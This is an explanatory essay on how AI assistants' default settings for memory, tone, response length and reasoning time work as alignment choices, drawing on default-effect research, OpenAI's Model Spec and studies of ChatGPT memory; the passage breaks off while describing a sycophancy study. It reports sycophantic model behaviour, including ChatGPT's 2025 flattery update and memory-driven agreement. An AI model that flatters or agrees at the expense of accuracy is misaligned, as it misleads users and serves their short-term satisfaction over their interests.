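# Product defaults in AI assistants as alignment decisions: memory, persona, response length and follow-up prompts

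## How an assistant's defaults are set, and how many users change them

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a great mass of text how to produce more of it, and each company has to settle how its assistant behaves when the user has expressed no wish either way. Does it remember last week's conversation? Is it warm or dry? Does it write one paragraph or nine, and does it finish by offering to do something else? A default is what the assistant does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has chosen otherwise. (Businesses come into it because a bank, say, can build its own service on one of these models and set the manner itself.)

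Defaults for memory, persona, response length and follow-up prompts look like product choices, similar to the factory settings on a phone. One can also see them as decisions about alignment, which means making an AI system's behaviour fit the intentions and interests of the people it serves and affects. On that view, it would matter a good deal if companies set them without much examination. How far the view holds depends partly on where defaults come from and how many people ever change them.

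### Five places to set a default

When a user types only "Should I quit my job?", the company has already had five chances to shape the reply: post-training, the system prompt, features such as memory, the interface and the settings menu.

Post-training comes after a model has learned from text, and it gives the model its manner, habits and limits. Without it, the model might follow the question with six more questions, as in a forum thread. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by other models. Then it gives the model a prompt, collects the responses, scores them, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring kinds of response become more likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, which cover whether answers are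 correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. How the company weights the signals matters as much as which ones it uses. Post-training sets the basic form of the reply to the would-be quitter, which could be a verdict, a list of considerations, or a question about savings. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a February 2026 update to the model GPT-5.2 Instant gave it a more measured tone and put the most important information first more reliably when people sought advice. Outside developers who use the model without ChatGPT also received the update, which suggests that the change was in the model itself.

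The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation, usually unseen by the user. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) describes how the provider joins its own instructions, the conversation so far and the user's new question into a single input for the model. A question like "Should I quit my job?" therefore reaches the model with a page or more of company text above it, perhaps including a line about being conversational. Editing that text is far quicker than retraining the model. In January 2026, OpenAI used a system prompt update to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. In April 2025, when an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night as a stopgap. Restoring the earlier model then took about 24 hours.

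Features such as memory add information about the user to the model's input. *Tracking Conversations* explains that in ChatGPT this can include memories the user asked the assistant to keep and others the software inferred from past chats. If the quitter complained about a manager in March, the answer may mention the manager. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, measured how much personal accounts alter answers. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts, then gave those prompts to the bare models with no history. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, the bare models named Tesla 93% of the time and the personal accounts 35%. The comparison cannot isolate memory, because the accounts also included the companies' system prompts and users' own settings. Still, a shared system prompt would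 more likely shift all the answers in the same direction than make them vary.

The interface, meaning everything on the screen around the words, determines which model receives the question, what form the answer takes and what the user can click next. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT has been able to mix text with diagrams, calculators and side-by-side comparisons since October 2026, and it can choose the format automatically. The user who asked about quitting might get a table comparing staying with leaving without having asked for one. The same month, OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex, its coding tool, that drafts the user's next message in the text box unless the user turns it off.

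The settings menu comes last, and every setting in it has a default. ChatGPT users can choose a preset personality, turn memory off and, since December 2025, ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Other products have similar controls. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited 87 chatbot apps in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* and listed nine security and privacy controls, including a memory switch. A user who has never opened the menu gets the default warmth and formatting, and whatever memory setting the account came with.

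Training a model for an optional setting can also change its default behavior. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of goblin and gremlin metaphors in the company's models to a reward signal for "Nerdy", a personality preset that users had to select. The signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. OpenAI applied it only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions.

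Companies often choose between two versions of a default with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the changed version and the company compares their behaviour with that of the rest. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people prefer, and patterns of use. In January and February 2026, OpenAI twice shortened the standard time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning before it answers, citing its testing and an observation that users prefer faster responses. Because other people had liked the speed, someone who asked that model the job question in February would have got an answer with less reasoning behind it than in December.

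### Defaults, hard rules and options

A user can override a default by asking or by changing a setting. For example, a user who writes "be blunt, two sentences" will normally get two blunt sentences. No request or setting can change a hard rule. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority and reserves the top level for rules that nobody can override in a conversation. An option is a behaviour that the company offers but leaves turned off, so users have to know it exists and find it.

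Companies move behaviours from one of these categories to another. ChatGPT's automatic switching between quick answers and slower reasoning, for example, was the default when it arrived in August 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI removed it for users of the free plan and of Go, a cheaper paid plan, who could then choose reasoning from a menu. For subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, it became a switch behind a "Configure" button in March 2026 and disappeared that September. ChatGPT still switches models automatically for safety purposes, and the announcement mentioned no way to decline that. Companies also remove options, as when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and moved the people who had selected it back to the default.

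### What research on defaults has found

How much these defaults matter depends on how many users keep them. Most of the research on this comes from outside computing, and its most famous example is organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. One group had to imagine moving to a state where nobody is a donor without signing up (opt-in), another to a state where everybody is a donor unless they decline (opt-out), and a third had to choose with no default. Changing the answer took one click. 42% agreed to donate under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. The near match between the last two figures suggests that the opt-in default was keeping people from something most of them would choose if asked.

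Johnson and Goldstein also compared organ donation across European countries. Consent rates ran from about 4% to 28% where people had to opt in and from about 86% to nearly 100% where they had to opt out. Actual donations differed much less. After adjusting for hospitals' transplant capacity, education and religion, they estimated that an opt-out rule raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or by about 16%. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a later review, likewise treats presumed consent as one factor among many. An assistant's default can similarly determine a setting for almost everyone but have a far smaller effect on what people do.

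In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, from studies that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no significant effect and two went in the opposite direction. Almost none of this variation looked like sampling error.

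Three mechanisms might produce the default effect. People may take the default as a recommendation (endorsement), treat it as something they already have and dislike giving it up (endowment), or keep it to save themselves trouble (ease). Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects when defaults operated through endorsement or endowment, and larger effects in consumer decisions than in environmental ones. Choosing an assistant's settings is a consumer decision, and users could easily take a feature being on by default as the maker's advice, so there is some reason to expect a strong effect, although none of this research tested chatbots.

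White and colleagues (2021) report in *The Limits of Defaults* that setting the desired behaviour as the default helped more when people had little time to decide. When they had longer to think, the advantage was trivial or absent. The paper combines four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, with four pilots. Someone who opens an assistant to ask about quitting a job probably won't think for long about the memory setting.

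A larger dispute about how well nudges work bears on these numbers. A nudge changes how choices are presented but leaves every option open, and defaults are one kind. *The effectiveness of nudging*, published by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues in 2022, pooled more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues replied the same year that journals publish successes more readily than failures. When they corrected for this publication bias, the average fell to 0.04, which is close to zero.

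This leaves more support for defaults than for nudges in general, but less than the figure of 0.68 would suggest. Maier and colleagues found evidence against an average effect for nudges that supply information or reminders. For nudges that restructure the choice, which include defaults, their result was inconclusive, and they noted that the studies varied enough for some nudges to work even if the average one does not. Jachimowicz and colleagues had run their own checks for publication bias. In one, they estimated that eight studies with larger effects were missing and that adding them would raise the average to 0.80. In another, they found no significant asymmetry, but they warned that this test is unreliable when results vary this much. The correction Maier and colleagues used is more demanding.

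The better evidence that defaults affect behaviour comes from records less prone to selective publication, such as national donor registers and company pension plans. In one well-known case, which Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement plan when enrolment was automatic. Defaults sometimes sway a great many people, but we can't safely assume that the 27-point average will hold in a new setting such as a chatbot.

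### How many people change an assistant's defaults

For assistants, the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison involves reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and so take longer but do better on hard problems. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users generally had to select one from a menu. On 7 August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes as a single system that answers some questions quickly and thinks longer about others. Three days later Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, from 7% to 24%. The programmer Willison (2025) took these figures to show how few people had ever used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o, the default, to a stronger model.

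Use of reasoning rose at least sevenfold among free users and more than threefold among Plus users, but Altman did not distinguish between users the software had switched automatically and users who had asked for reasoning themselves. It was also launch week, after what Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) describes as weeks of hype, and OpenAI had just removed many of the older models that people might otherwise have kept using. The company was also changing how much reasoning each plan allowed; Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reports that Altman cited the growing use as grounds for higher limits. Without a comparison group, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of these factors contributed to the increase.

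The "before" figures are more informative, and they need no comparison group. On an ordinary day more than 99% of free users and 93% of Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model. Some had no hard question to ask, and others may have run into limits, but the Plus subscribers were paying for access to these models. OpenAI later withdrew automatic switching, first from free users and then from subscribers. It published no usage figures when it did so, so the public doesn't know whether use of reasoning models fell again.

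No company appears to have published the share of users who change their assistant's personality or turn off its memory. The closest figure comes from OpenAI's goblin investigation, where answers under the Nerdy preset made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses. That is a share of responses, not users, so a few heavy users could account for much of it, and it covers only one of several presets. The Independent's *OpenAI launches 'Quirky' new personality for ChatGPT* lists some of the others. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications when the company extended the range in November 2025, gave no figures either. She wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that one default could not meet everyone's needs, that many people prefer "simple, guided control" to a large number of settings, and that some even turn off memory and delete every chat.

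One reason so few people change these settings may be that the controls are out of view. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten participants did tasks with a chatbot laid out like ChatGPT, where the controls for memory and for the use of chats in training sit behind the profile icon. None of the participants looked for them. When the researchers put the same two controls in a panel beside the conversation, eight of the ten explored them and five used at least one. A privacy study with ten participants is not enough to estimate how many people in the general public would do the same.

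Many people also don't know that there is anything to change. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of June 2026, 53% of respondents did not know or were not sure that companies use their conversations for training. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in that result. Knowing about a control may not be enough either. Kwesi and colleagues studied 354 Americans who turn to chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Participants struggled to understand how a training opt-out works and often doubted that the controls would do what the companies promised.

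In one case, most users did choose for themselves. ChatGPT's Health feature can draw on a person's medical records and fitness data, and in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that more than 70% of the feature's users had chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking permission each time. Unlike a switch in a menu, a recurring permission request is hard to overlook and tiresome to leave in place. OpenAI then made the majority's choice the default for new connections, except for users who have changed the general permission setting. New users who want ChatGPT to ask each time now have to find the setting themselves.

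## When a product choice is an alignment decision

One could call OpenAI's change to the Health permission a matter of convenience or of alignment, depending on how one defines alignment.

A company's choice of default is an alignment decision when it determines how the assistant will behave towards people who have expressed no preference, and the realistic alternatives put different interests first. Those interests may be what the user wants at the moment, what is good for the user over time, what is good for other people, or what earns or saves the company money. If one alternative would be best for everybody, the choice is not an alignment decision. Motive doesn't matter, so a designer who is thinking only about a tidy screen can make an alignment decision without knowing it.

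By contrast, a usability choice, such as moving the copy button to where people look for it, makes it easier for them to do what they already want to do. A content policy determines which requests the assistant will refuse, whereas a default applies when the user hasn't said what they want. Manipulative interface design is wrong because it gets a choice out of people by confusing them or wearing them down, as when a company hides the button that cancels a subscription. A default can be a poor tradeoff for the user even if it is clearly labelled and easy to change.

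### What an assistant can be aligned to

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, a 2020 paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, compares six things an AI system could be aligned to: a person's literal instructions, the intention behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and well informed, the person's interests, or moral values.

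These readily lead to different answers. Suppose again that a user types "Should I quit my job?" An assistant that took the words literally would answer yes or no. One that followed the user's intention would help them think the decision through. One that followed revealed preferences would write whatever has kept similar people reading and clicking thumbs-up, which may well be encouragement. One concerned with the user's interests might ask a dull question about savings, and one guided by moral values would also consider any children who depend on the salary.

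Gabriel found problems with all the simpler targets. Behaviour, for instance, is a poor guide to what is good for people, who may act on bad information or on habits they would rather not have. Since people disagree about morality, he argued for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for discovering the one true morality and building it in. A company that chooses a default by comparing thumbs-up clicks and return visits in an A/B test has already picked revealed preferences as its target, even if nobody involved would describe it that way.

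### The argument in four premises

The case for treating defaults as alignment decisions runs as follows:

1. Most users keep the default.
2. The default changes what they believe or do, often without their noticing.
3. The alternatives trade users' lasting interests against their immediate satisfaction, against other people's interests, or against the company's revenue or costs.
4. Settling such a trade-off in a model's behaviour is what alignment consists of.

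Therefore the choice of default is an alignment decision, and it needs scrutiny to match.

The last clause depends on the further assumption that scrutiny should be proportional to the stakes. Most people would accept that assumption, but the premises are more open to dispute.

**Users can customise.** They can change ChatGPT's defaults in its settings or, more quickly, by typing a request into the chat. This objection is stronger for length and tone than for memory, because anyone annoyed by a long answer can see that it is long and ask for a shorter one. But an option doesn't help people who don't use it, and before August 2025 more than 99% of ChatGPT's free users didn't use a reasoning model on a typical day. The companies have published no comparable figures for personality and memory settings, so the premise that most users keep those defaults rests on analogy.

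Newer assistants adapt to each person unasked, but the rule for how they adapt is itself a default. Someone has to decide how readily the assistant draws conclusions about a user, and from what evidence. This answers a subtler version of the objection, which is that adaptation may leave hardly anyone on the default after a few weeks. Users will also find this rule harder to spot than a switch in a menu.

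The most serious objection is probably that the effects may be small. Nearly everyone can keep a default setting without it changing much of what they do. Opt-out rules for organ donation, for example, were associated with far higher consent but only modestly more donations. A slightly warmer tone or a longer answer may likewise do little to change a user's beliefs and habits.

A general argument can't establish how large the effects are, and each effect has to be measured separately. A default might have no effect on someone's opinions but still affect whether they check an answer before acting on it or come back at midnight to talk. The premise doesn't depend on the words "often without their noticing", because a default can do harm that users notice, as with the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update in April 2025. The premise is therefore best treated as a claim that needs evidence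 for each default.

**Companies and users often want the same thing.** A person who gets a good answer comes back and may pay. OpenAI (2025) reasoned similarly about the businesses that build on its models. In the October 2025 Model Spec, it gave them broad latitude, trusting that those that restrict their users too much will do worse in an open market.

However, competition only discourages faults that customers can see. Customers notice at once when an answer is slow, but they can't tell when it is slightly worse reasoned. The companies' own promises also suggest that their interests can diverge from users' interests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points to a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. That promise would be unnecessary if the interests always coincided, though it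 isn't evidence that OpenAI has broken it. Where the interests do coincide, the objection is right, and the choice is not an alignment decision under the definition above.

**The term "alignment decision" would be useless if it covered every interface choice.** Worse, the label might draw attention away from more serious risks, such as AI systems that deceive their overseers or help someone make a weapon. The definition addresses the first worry by excluding choices that involve no real trade-off, which must be most of the thousands a product team makes in a year.

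The second worry is harder to dismiss because staff and money are limited. OpenAI keeps the two kinds of work in separate documents. Its Preparedness Framework covers risks from the most advanced capabilities, and its Model Spec covers behaviour across ordinary situations. OpenAI also tests how well its models follow the Spec, including on personality and tone, so at least one large developer already treats these as part of its alignment work. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that takes anything away from work on deception or weapons.

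OpenAI says the Spec covers the model and not the entire product, and it lists memory and custom instructions among the product features outside it. Read strictly, "a trade-off in a model's behaviour" would then exclude the choice to have memory on at all. This division is sensible for organising documents, but it is a poor guide to how the product affects users. If an assistant brings up an old illness at a bad moment, it doesn't help the user to learn that a feature supplied the fact and the model only phrased it. The premise therefore works better with "assistant" in place of "model".

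### Emoji and thinking time

Even a choice as small as whether to use emoji can be part of an alignment decision, depending on the context. If ChatGPT puts a tomato emoji after a pasta recipe, some people will like it and others will find it childish, but nobody's lasting interests depend on it, so the choice is one of taste or usability. But an assistant that adds hearts to every message to a lonely teenager presents itself as a friend or more, and whether it does so plausibly affects the teenager. The alignment decision in that case is whether to give the assistant an affectionate persona, which the hearts are part of.

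OpenAI's changes to thinking time are harder to classify. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and on 3 February it made what it called another small reduction to Standard, the default. It described these changes as part of ongoing experiments to balance answer quality against speed.

That is a trade-off by OpenAI's own account. Users get faster answers immediately, but most can't tell if the quality drops. Less thinking also takes less computing, which saves the company money, although OpenAI did not give cost as a reason. Shortening the default was an alignment decision if the loss of quality is real, even on a small share of questions about tax or medicine, and a good usability choice if the loss is negligible. Outsiders can't settle which it was, because OpenAI's notice didn't include how much the shorter settings reduce quality. I suspect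 it was a minor alignment decision.

In the same January update, OpenAI also accidentally lowered the Extended setting, which it restored on 4 February, 25 days later. People select Extended because they want more reasoning; it is not a default. Since nobody decided to lower it, this wasn't an alignment decision either. But its effect was arguably worse than that of the deliberate change, because for more than three weeks people who had explicitly asked for more reasoning got less than they asked for. A company would miss a case like this if it reviewed only its decisions and didn't also check what the product actually does.

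### Authority levels in the Model Spec

OpenAI assigns a level of authority to every principle in its Model Spec and to every instruction the model receives. When two conflict, the one with the higher level takes precedence, so how easily a default can be overridden depends on its level.

| Level | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation | Avoiding any contribution to catastrophic harm |
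| System | Only OpenAI | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The business building on the model, or OpenAI | A bank's instruction to discuss only banking |
| User | An explicit instruction from the user or the business | Truthfulness and objectivity |
| Guideline | Context alone | Tone, or avoiding swear words |

OpenAI writes down defaults to make its models more predictable. Someone who asks for code might want only the code or might want an explanation with it. If the model tried to work this out from general principles every time, people would find it harder to know what to expect.

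The difference between the bottom two levels matters most for defaults. A user-level default stays in place until somebody explicitly changes it, while a hint can be enough to override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without ever mentioning swearing. A user's history can also override a guideline. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to leave users in charge and avoid being paternalistic.

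Classing a default as a guideline therefore means accepting that it may change without anyone asking. Someone who writes to ChatGPT in a jokey way for months may get jokier answers, and OpenAI regards that as the system working properly. But it says truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A default's level thus reflects a judgement about which changes people ought to be able to see. Putting tone at the lowest level assumes that tone can shift without affecting accuracy or attachment. That is an empirical assumption, and if it proved false for warmth, for example, warmth would be at the wrong level.

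### Does style carry values?

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published the eighth version of the Spec, reorganised around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept the five levels but removed most of the detailed guidance on style. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) that the August version had a chapter on appropriate style, with headings such as "love humanity" and "be warm" and others on using Markdown (a simple code for headings and lists) and keeping spoken answers short. OpenAI says it deliberately left style, personality and many details of interaction unspecified in the new version so that users' preferences can fill them in.

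Some defaults remain firmer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a user can explicitly ask the model to take a particular side, but the model should not infer that request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. If the person asking about the job seems to hope for a yes, the model should not treat that hope as an instruction.

When OpenAI cut the pages on style, it also added a section on context, which covers memories, earlier conversations, files and the output of other software. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a report from a German trade site, describes the rules. The model should not use information merely because it has it. It should not turn a one-off request into a standing preference, and it should keep what the user said separate from what it has inferred. It must not claim to have deleted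 or forgotten something when it doesn't know that. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. In one of OpenAI's examples, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it later drafts a message to her colleagues.

In another example, described by 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both ignoring the earlier request and flatly refusing the order as violations. The model should ask whether the user intends to make an exception or would like to wait before deciding. This example, from a public document about model behaviour, shows the conflict between immediate wants and lasting interests described in the third premise.

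In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the cuts. He found the new version much like the old one overall but called it a mistake to play down kindness, curiosity and love of humanity. OpenAI had described the change as retiring style guidance, and Mowshowitz replied that loving humanity is not a style. He notes that "love humanity" and "be curious" had been user-level sections and that OpenAI did not remove them entirely, but he would have preferred to see them move up the hierarchy.

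That detail about levels supports Mowshowitz's case more than he suggests. OpenAI puts truthfulness at user level, where only an explicit request can override a default. Its earlier classification therefore gave these two more weight than a preference for short paragraphs. In March 2026 OpenAI also conceded that warmth can conflict with honesty, explaining that the model should be polite but not tell white lies, since those could amount to sycophancy. Two instructions can only conflict in this way if both can affect what the user believes. The Markdown rule is different, and I doubt Mowshowitz would mind losing it.

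The argument for OpenAI's approach is that some people want a warm assistant and others a dry one, so a company that writes "be warm" into its rules has chosen for all of them. Leaving tone to preference respects users more, at least once they have shown a preference. But a new user hasn't shown one, so post-training and the system prompt set the tone of the first answer. Deleting the written guidance therefore leaves a default in place and makes it harder to read about. Under the August version, a critic could cite a heading and argue that ChatGPT wasn't following it. Critics can no longer do that for most matters of style, though they can still test the product.

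### What Anthropic says about engagement

Anthropic addresses the tension between users' satisfaction and their lasting interests more directly in the new constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. This long document describes how the models should think and act, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic writes that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and that it doesn't want Claude to do this. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We go back to such a person because they add something to our lives, not out of compulsion.

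The constitution also has a test for reliance, which is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and then Claude can just supply the code. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give that support while helping the person find other sources of it.

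Endorsement on reflection is close to what Gabriel describes as the preferences a person would have if rational and well informed. OpenAI's guidance partly reflects this idea. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think, for instance before sending an angry email. The model may raise the point, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. More broadly, Mowshowitz sees OpenAI as relying on rules of action and Anthropic as relying on character and virtue.

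Both companies accept in writing that an assistant can please people in ways that are bad for them, and both treat avoiding this as part of how a model should behave. That is most of what the third and fourth premises require. But OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Both documents are also mainly about the model. A rule about how the model should write its answers may not apply to a product team testing whether a suggested next message brings more people back, because that team is working on the interface.

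## Persistent memory

Persistent memory carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones. It can change an assistant's judgments as well as what it knows about the user. For example, the same model can tell the same person that they were right or wrong depending on whether its input includes notes from earlier chats.

### From a chat to the model's input

The first step is extraction. In the version of ChatGPT studied in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model could save a sentence about the user at any point in a conversation by sending it to a tool named "bio". According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT may extract memories after each message, while Claude does so at the end of a session.

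The software stores the result as ordinary text. This text can be a list of short statements, such as "The user is vegetarian", or a memory profile, which is a short summary that the software revises as new chats come in.

Many assistants send the model all of a user's stored memories with each new question. Pulipaka and colleagues write this as *p* = *M* ‖ *q*, where *p* is the text the model answers from, *M* is the full set of memories, *q* is the question, and ‖ means joining the texts end to end. A more selective system turns each memory and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and sends only the memories whose numbers are close to the question's. Alternatively, a second model can read the memories and choose which to send. ChatGPT also searches old conversations for relevant passages.

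Finally, the software puts the notes into the system prompt, usually with an instruction on how to use them. That instruction may be as short as "personalise your answers".

### Saved memories, past chats and the rewritten profile

OpenAI has added three kinds of memory to ChatGPT since 2024. The first, saved memories, launched in April 2024. If a user told ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July, for example, it would add the trip to a list that the user could open and edit. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), its account of the feature's development, acknowledges that the list missed anything the model hadn't saved and that its entries became outdated.

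In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to refer to past chats. A background process, which the company calls dreaming, goes through old conversations and selects what to carry forward. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of someone who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Willison (2025) thought the change made a huge difference to how ChatGPT works, because it could now behave as if it recalled earlier conversations and would keep customising itself. The closest thing to an official announcement he could find was a tweet.

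The third kind arrived in June 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose profile that replaced the bullet points, with headings such as work, hobbies and travel. ChatGPT updates the profile without being asked, so a line about going to Singapore becomes a line about having gone once the trip is over. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* adds that OpenAI also wanted to stop entries from contradicting one another, as they could in the old list.

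The new profile solves a real problem, but it may blur the distinction between what a user has said and what the model has inferred. Under the current Model Spec, models should keep the two separate. That is fairly easy with a list in which each entry comes from one message, but harder with a paragraph that a program has rewritten dozens of times. Users can't fully check the profile either, because the page they see is a summary that may leave out some memories.

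### What is on by default, and how to turn it off

The June 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory updates automatically by default. OpenAI released it first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, and planned to extend it to the free and Go plans and to other countries over the following weeks. Users who preferred the old list had to select it in the settings. OpenAI also doubled memory capacity for Plus and Pro subscribers.

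The default has also depended on where people live. When references to past chats reached free users in June 2025, those in nearly all of Europe had to opt in, according to TechRadar's *Free ChatGPT users can finally stop re-explaining themselves in every session*. Most other users with memory enabled got the new version automatically. The free version covered days of conversation, while the subscriber version covered months. Comparing European and American accounts would help fill the gap in figures on how many people change their memory setting.

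The sources that memory draws on also vary. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history and that the Meta AI app tailors its answers with data from Facebook and Instagram. Either assistant may therefore personalise answers using information the user never typed into a chatbot.

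OpenAI limits memory in some parts of ChatGPT by default. Temporary chats neither use nor create memories, although since August 2026 users can choose a personalised version when they start one. Fast answers, which ChatGPT gives to common factual questions, also don't use memory. Shared projects can use only conversations from the same project. Computer History, which records what a person does in selected apps and websites on a Mac, is off until the user turns it on. OpenAI evidently thinks some kinds of memory require the user's explicit consent.

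Users can see what ChatGPT has kept by opening the memory summary in the settings. There they can highlight a passage to correct it or type an instruction about which topics to avoid. Since June 2026 they can also choose "Delete and turn off memory". This doesn't delete their chats, and if they later turn memory back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from them. Removing a fact permanently therefore also means deleting the chats that contain it.

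### What ChatGPT wrote down about 65 people

Dash and colleagues examined what ChatGPT stores about people, using data files donated by 80 regular users, about a third of them American and most of the rest European. The users had requested these files themselves. European data protection law (the GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Sixty-five users had saved memories, with 2,050 entries in total, all from before the June 2026 change.

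Only 84 of them, or 4%, followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT created the other 96% unasked. The phrases that Dash and colleagues list are English, and many participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. It would have had to miss a great many to change the picture, though. OpenAI's help page describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. For this group, that was true of about one entry in 25. (The company's documentation also says that ChatGPT may save useful details without a request, so the practice is within its stated policy, but a reader of the first sentence alone would get the wrong idea.)

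About 52% of the entries contained what the researchers call psychological information. Of these, 73% fell under "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded emotions. A note that someone wants to learn Spanish could count as psychological, so the 52% is less alarming than it first looks. One less typical entry recorded a fear of failure over career decisions, and another recorded that the user had been feeling lonely.

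OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. Yet 35% of the participants had health information in their ChatGPT memories. Of all memory entries, 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data from its specially protected categories, such as health and religion. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply these labels, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100, so the percentages are rough. Some of the health entries may also be among the few that users explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember.

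The headline figure, that 84% of entries were directly grounded in what users had said, measures shared vocabulary rather than accuracy. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The overlap fell to 47% when the researchers compared entries only with the message that had triggered them.

In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o compared each memory entry with the conversation history and judged whether the entry followed from it. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. In one weakly supported case, the user had asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana." Some of the apparent errors came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to, so the true error rate is probably below the combined 9%.

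That is decent note-taking, but the test checks only whether an entry matches what the user said, and users say things that aren't true. One entry recorded that a user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" because doctors were hard to reach and money was short. A company could use such a note to make its assistant either more careful with this person or more accommodating, and nothing in the note determines which.

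### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In May 2025, after withdrawing a sycophantic update released in April, OpenAI wrote that memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

Jain and colleagues measured the effect with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions. They averaged 90 questions each, on ten different days. The researchers then had five models answer ten requests for personal advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten cases. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

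An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a 300-answer sample. Each model answered first with no background, then with a student's full conversation history, and then with a memory profile that the researchers had distilled from that history.

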